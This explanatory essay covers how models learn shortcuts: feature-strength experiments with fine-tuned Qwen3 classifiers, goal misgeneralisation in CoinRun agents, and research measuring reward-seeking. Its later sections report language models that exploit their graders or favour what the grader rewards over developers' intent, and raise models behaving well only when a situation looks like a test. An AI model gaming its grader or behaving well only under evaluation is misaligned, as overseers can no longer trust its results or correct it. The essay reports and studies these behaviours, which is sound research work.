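The errors on *Humanity's First Exam* are hard to trace to shortcuts because nobody controlled which features occurred together in the models' training data. In 2026 a researcher controlled this while fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories. The first category held only Spanish passages containing computer code, and the second held only English prose. When the fine-tuned model was given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

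Two features are confounded when they always occur together like this. Colored MNIST is only partly confounded, since its training pictures include conflicting examples, and in most of these the label matches the colour. The text data contain no conflicting examples, so a language rule and a code rule are both right on every training passage and every ID test passage. The model, the training method or the way the features appear in the text must therefore determine which rule is learned, as with the digits joined to photographs.

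### One strength score per feature

The researcher tested 37 features, each with two values. Some concern the surface of a text, such as capital letters or a single planted word. Others concern style, subject or behaviour, such as whether a passage is formal or casual or whether its claims are true. The features form 666 pairs, and all but three could be combined into suitable passages. The researcher trained on each of the remaining 663 pairs in both arrangements, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose, which makes 1,326 contests. One AI model wrote most of the passages, taking the topics for both categories from the same pool, and another checked that each passage had the right two features.

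For each contest, the researcher took the model's log-odds on the two kinds of conflicting passage and averaged them. The average $d_{AB}$ is positive if the model follows feature A and negative if it follows feature B. A single number per feature, its strength $s$, turned out to predict this average fairly well:

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the model would typically give odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the category that language indicates.

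The researcher compared classifiers made by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, with linear probes, which leave the model unchanged and fit a linear classifier to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a passage. To test the strength scores, the researcher left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the scores to the other pairs, and predicted which of the two features in the omitted pair the classifier would follow.

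| Measure | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature correctly predicted, held-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, given that A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift in log-odds when the weaker feature is more intense | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Language and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole passage. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim), harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on examples where the lies also share a style may therefore learn to detect the style instead. In the test with more intense features, the researcher made every sentence of some passages an absurd falsehood, and the fine-tuned model still sorted examples of these passages by their flat tone.

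A model this small may not store enough facts to detect many false claims, which could partly explain the weakness. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, but apart from harmfulness they mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking.

A fixed strength for each feature can't fully explain which feature a model learns. When one category contained confident, cheerful passages and the other hedged, gloomy ones, the fine-tuned model learned to tell them apart by mood. When the categories were instead confident, gloomy passages and hedged, cheerful ones, it learned to use confidence. The researcher found no conclusive explanation for this reversal.

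### Why a probe follows the larger feature

For linear probes, a short calculation shows where the strengths come from. Suppose that the activations for a passage, averaged over its words, are

$$h = m + a\,u + b\,v$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are +1 or −1 and give the values of the two features, $u$ and $v$ are the changes that the features make to the activations, and $m$ is what all passages have in common. In training $a$ always equals $b$, so the two categories centre on $m+u+v$ and $m-u-v$. A simple probe then measures how far a passage lies along the direction $u+v$. For a conflicting passage with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the result is

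$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2$$

When the two features' effects on the activations simply add, the probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more, and its preference is exactly the difference between the two features' strengths. The two-input linear model favoured the larger feature in the same way, and Hermann and colleagues' notion of availability is closely related. The effects don't add exactly in real activations, but the measured size of a feature's effect still predicted its strength for probes well.

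Fine-tuned models fit this account less closely. A random string that occurred once in a passage influenced them far more than expected from its small effect on the average activations. Across the 37 features, the strengths for probes and for fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so a feature's strength depends partly on the training method. Strength carried over well between models, however, and the fine-tuning ranking for Qwen3-1.7B had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings for four other models.

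### Naming the intended feature and adding conflicting passages

When the labels fit more than one feature, an instruction can specify which one is intended. The researcher added a sentence to the prompt that named one feature, such as the number of exact figures in the text, and asked the model to classify by that feature alone. In most contests between features, this moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature, including in most of the contests where that feature had been the weaker one. However, the model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the instruction worked even when it named lying as the feature.

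Naming hardly affected the probes. The instruction changed the model's answer, but the probes read the activations for the passage, which barely changed even though the instruction came first and could have affected them. In the formula, $u$ and $v$ stay the same, so the probe does too.

The instruction, like the balanced images in Waterbirds, adds information that the training data lack. Writing it takes much less work than producing balanced images, and the writer needs to know only the intended feature, not the shortcut.

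The researcher also tried adding passages on which the two features conflict. Their number mattered more than their share of the training data. In a stronger version, the researcher added a whole third group, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, but still left out English code. The language rule fails on the new group, but the code rule is not the only one that fits the data. A rule that answers "code" only for passages that are both Spanish and code also fits all three groups, and it gets English code wrong. Adding the third group was enough for the model to learn the intended feature in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the shortcut's strength exceeded that of the intended feature by more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying.

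When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, an instance of underspecification.

An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher is about 80% confident that the overall story is right, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and worries most about the generated passages. The central claim has the most support, since similar rankings appeared with other models, answer labels and training methods. The details about naming and the third group have been checked less.

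Perfect confounding is also rarer outside the laboratory. Scale Labs compared three methods of fine-tuning on artificial tasks in mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents, with a spurious correlation of either 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level. Ordinary training data contain spurious correlations too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found that language models learn to associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas, and that the structure can override an instruction's meaning.

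### The coin at the end of the level

In the feature-strength experiment, the researcher also trained the model to act differently on the two kinds of passage, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. In every pair with a clear difference in strength, the behaviour depended on the same feature as the classification. An agent, which chooses a series of actions, can rely on a shortcut in the same way. Most agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), in which they try actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely.

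The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on varied levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

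Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills out of distribution but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward on every training level, just as the language rule and the code rule led to the same score. Running to the right is therefore a shortcut in the strict sense, with reward in place of a label.

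Success rates can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper's remedy is to let the agent continue learning on the changed levels without reward information.

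Varying the training levels is simpler. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agents reached it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The coin always determines the reward in CoinRun, so every level with the coin away from its usual place rewards going to the coin rather than to that place. Conflicting pictures in Colored MNIST don't have this effect, because colour predicts the label more often than shape does. Variation doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

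In another maze, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line would follow colour or shape when offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the colour, in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The objects and training set-ups differed, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

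Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some in one stage and most in two stages with different targets. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for each of 276 pairs. As with the text features, one score per object summarised most of the choices. If the scores are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the agent reaches A first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

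so that a lead of 2 means 88%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required the choices to be so consistent, since each of these agents had only ever seen one object at a time.

The order of training also affected the agent's choices. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second target didn't share them. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature, which Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. Language models also go through several stages of training, so their final behaviour may depend on the order, but an experiment with coloured shapes in mazes can't establish that.

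### Doing what the grader rewards

Language models now get much of their training through RL, in which a grader, often another program, determines which answers earn reward. The rule "do whatever the grader rewards" fits this training perfectly, whatever the tasks are. Developers want the model to learn the rule "do what the developers intend" instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that the two rules lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Where the grader makes mistakes, the first rule earns more reward, much as colour predicts the training labels better than shape does in Colored MNIST.

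In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduce the problem using the examples of the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

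Statements placed in a prompt are an unreliable test, because a model may treat them with suspicion. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that presented a claim about the grader as fact. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two incompatible behaviours, such as two ways of writing a loop in the programming language Python.
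2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards the first behaviour and the developers prefer the second.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each shows the first behaviour.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the copies used the first behaviour in 70% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. Greater familiarity with one style of code can't produce the gap by itself, because the documents set the grader against another party.

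Højmark and colleagues applied the procedure to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps for pairs of other parties, such as users and developers, stayed small and changed less. The same pattern appeared when the choice was between breaking a promise to complete a task and honestly admitting failure. The documents' description of what the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

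As a check, they measured models already known to exploit their graders. For one way of writing loops, the average gap was 86 points for a grader-exploiting version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit its grader less strongly.

The o3 result comes from a single run, so the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This counts against the idea that any RL on tasks with checkable answers makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the models and their training differ.

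Calling reward-seeking a shortcut is an analogy. The relevant "feature" is the model's own estimate of what a grader wants, rather than a property of the input, and the researchers created the conflict afterwards with invented documents. The analogy still holds in an important way, because good results during training can't show which of the two rules the model is following.

Varied training might not help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which even a strategy that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training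 is varied enough.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that works only there. If the steps are split evenly across 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each local habit, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced by all 1,000.

Training in more varied environments removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. Variety worked in CoinRun because running to the right fails as soon as a few coins move. Doing what the grader rewards never fails in training, because the grader's reward defines success. More environments would expose this shortcut only if some of them had a better grader, or if the developers had another way to check for what they actually wanted.

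### When good behaviour carries over

Changing the content of the training data might make a model more likely to learn the right rule. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models behaved when they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, although advising someone is a very different task from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

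Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits. In effect, this training made the test in-distribution. The advice must have changed something more general, though we can't tell what from the behaviour alone.

OpenAI has also reported broad transfer. It used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and the trained models improved on most of the more than 50 benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with their own data. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and better resisted prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their artificial data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

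These successes are exceptions to the general pattern. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This claim is an overall judgement, not the result of one experiment, and it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training transfer much better than others.

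Poor transfer of this kind is an OOD failure, but nobody has shown that a shortcut causes it. The model might be using a shortcut, behaving well only where some cue marks the situation as a test. Or training might not have changed its behaviour elsewhere, in which case there is no misleading cue. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases like the Spanish prose and English code, where the suspected cue and the intended reason for good behaviour call for different actions.
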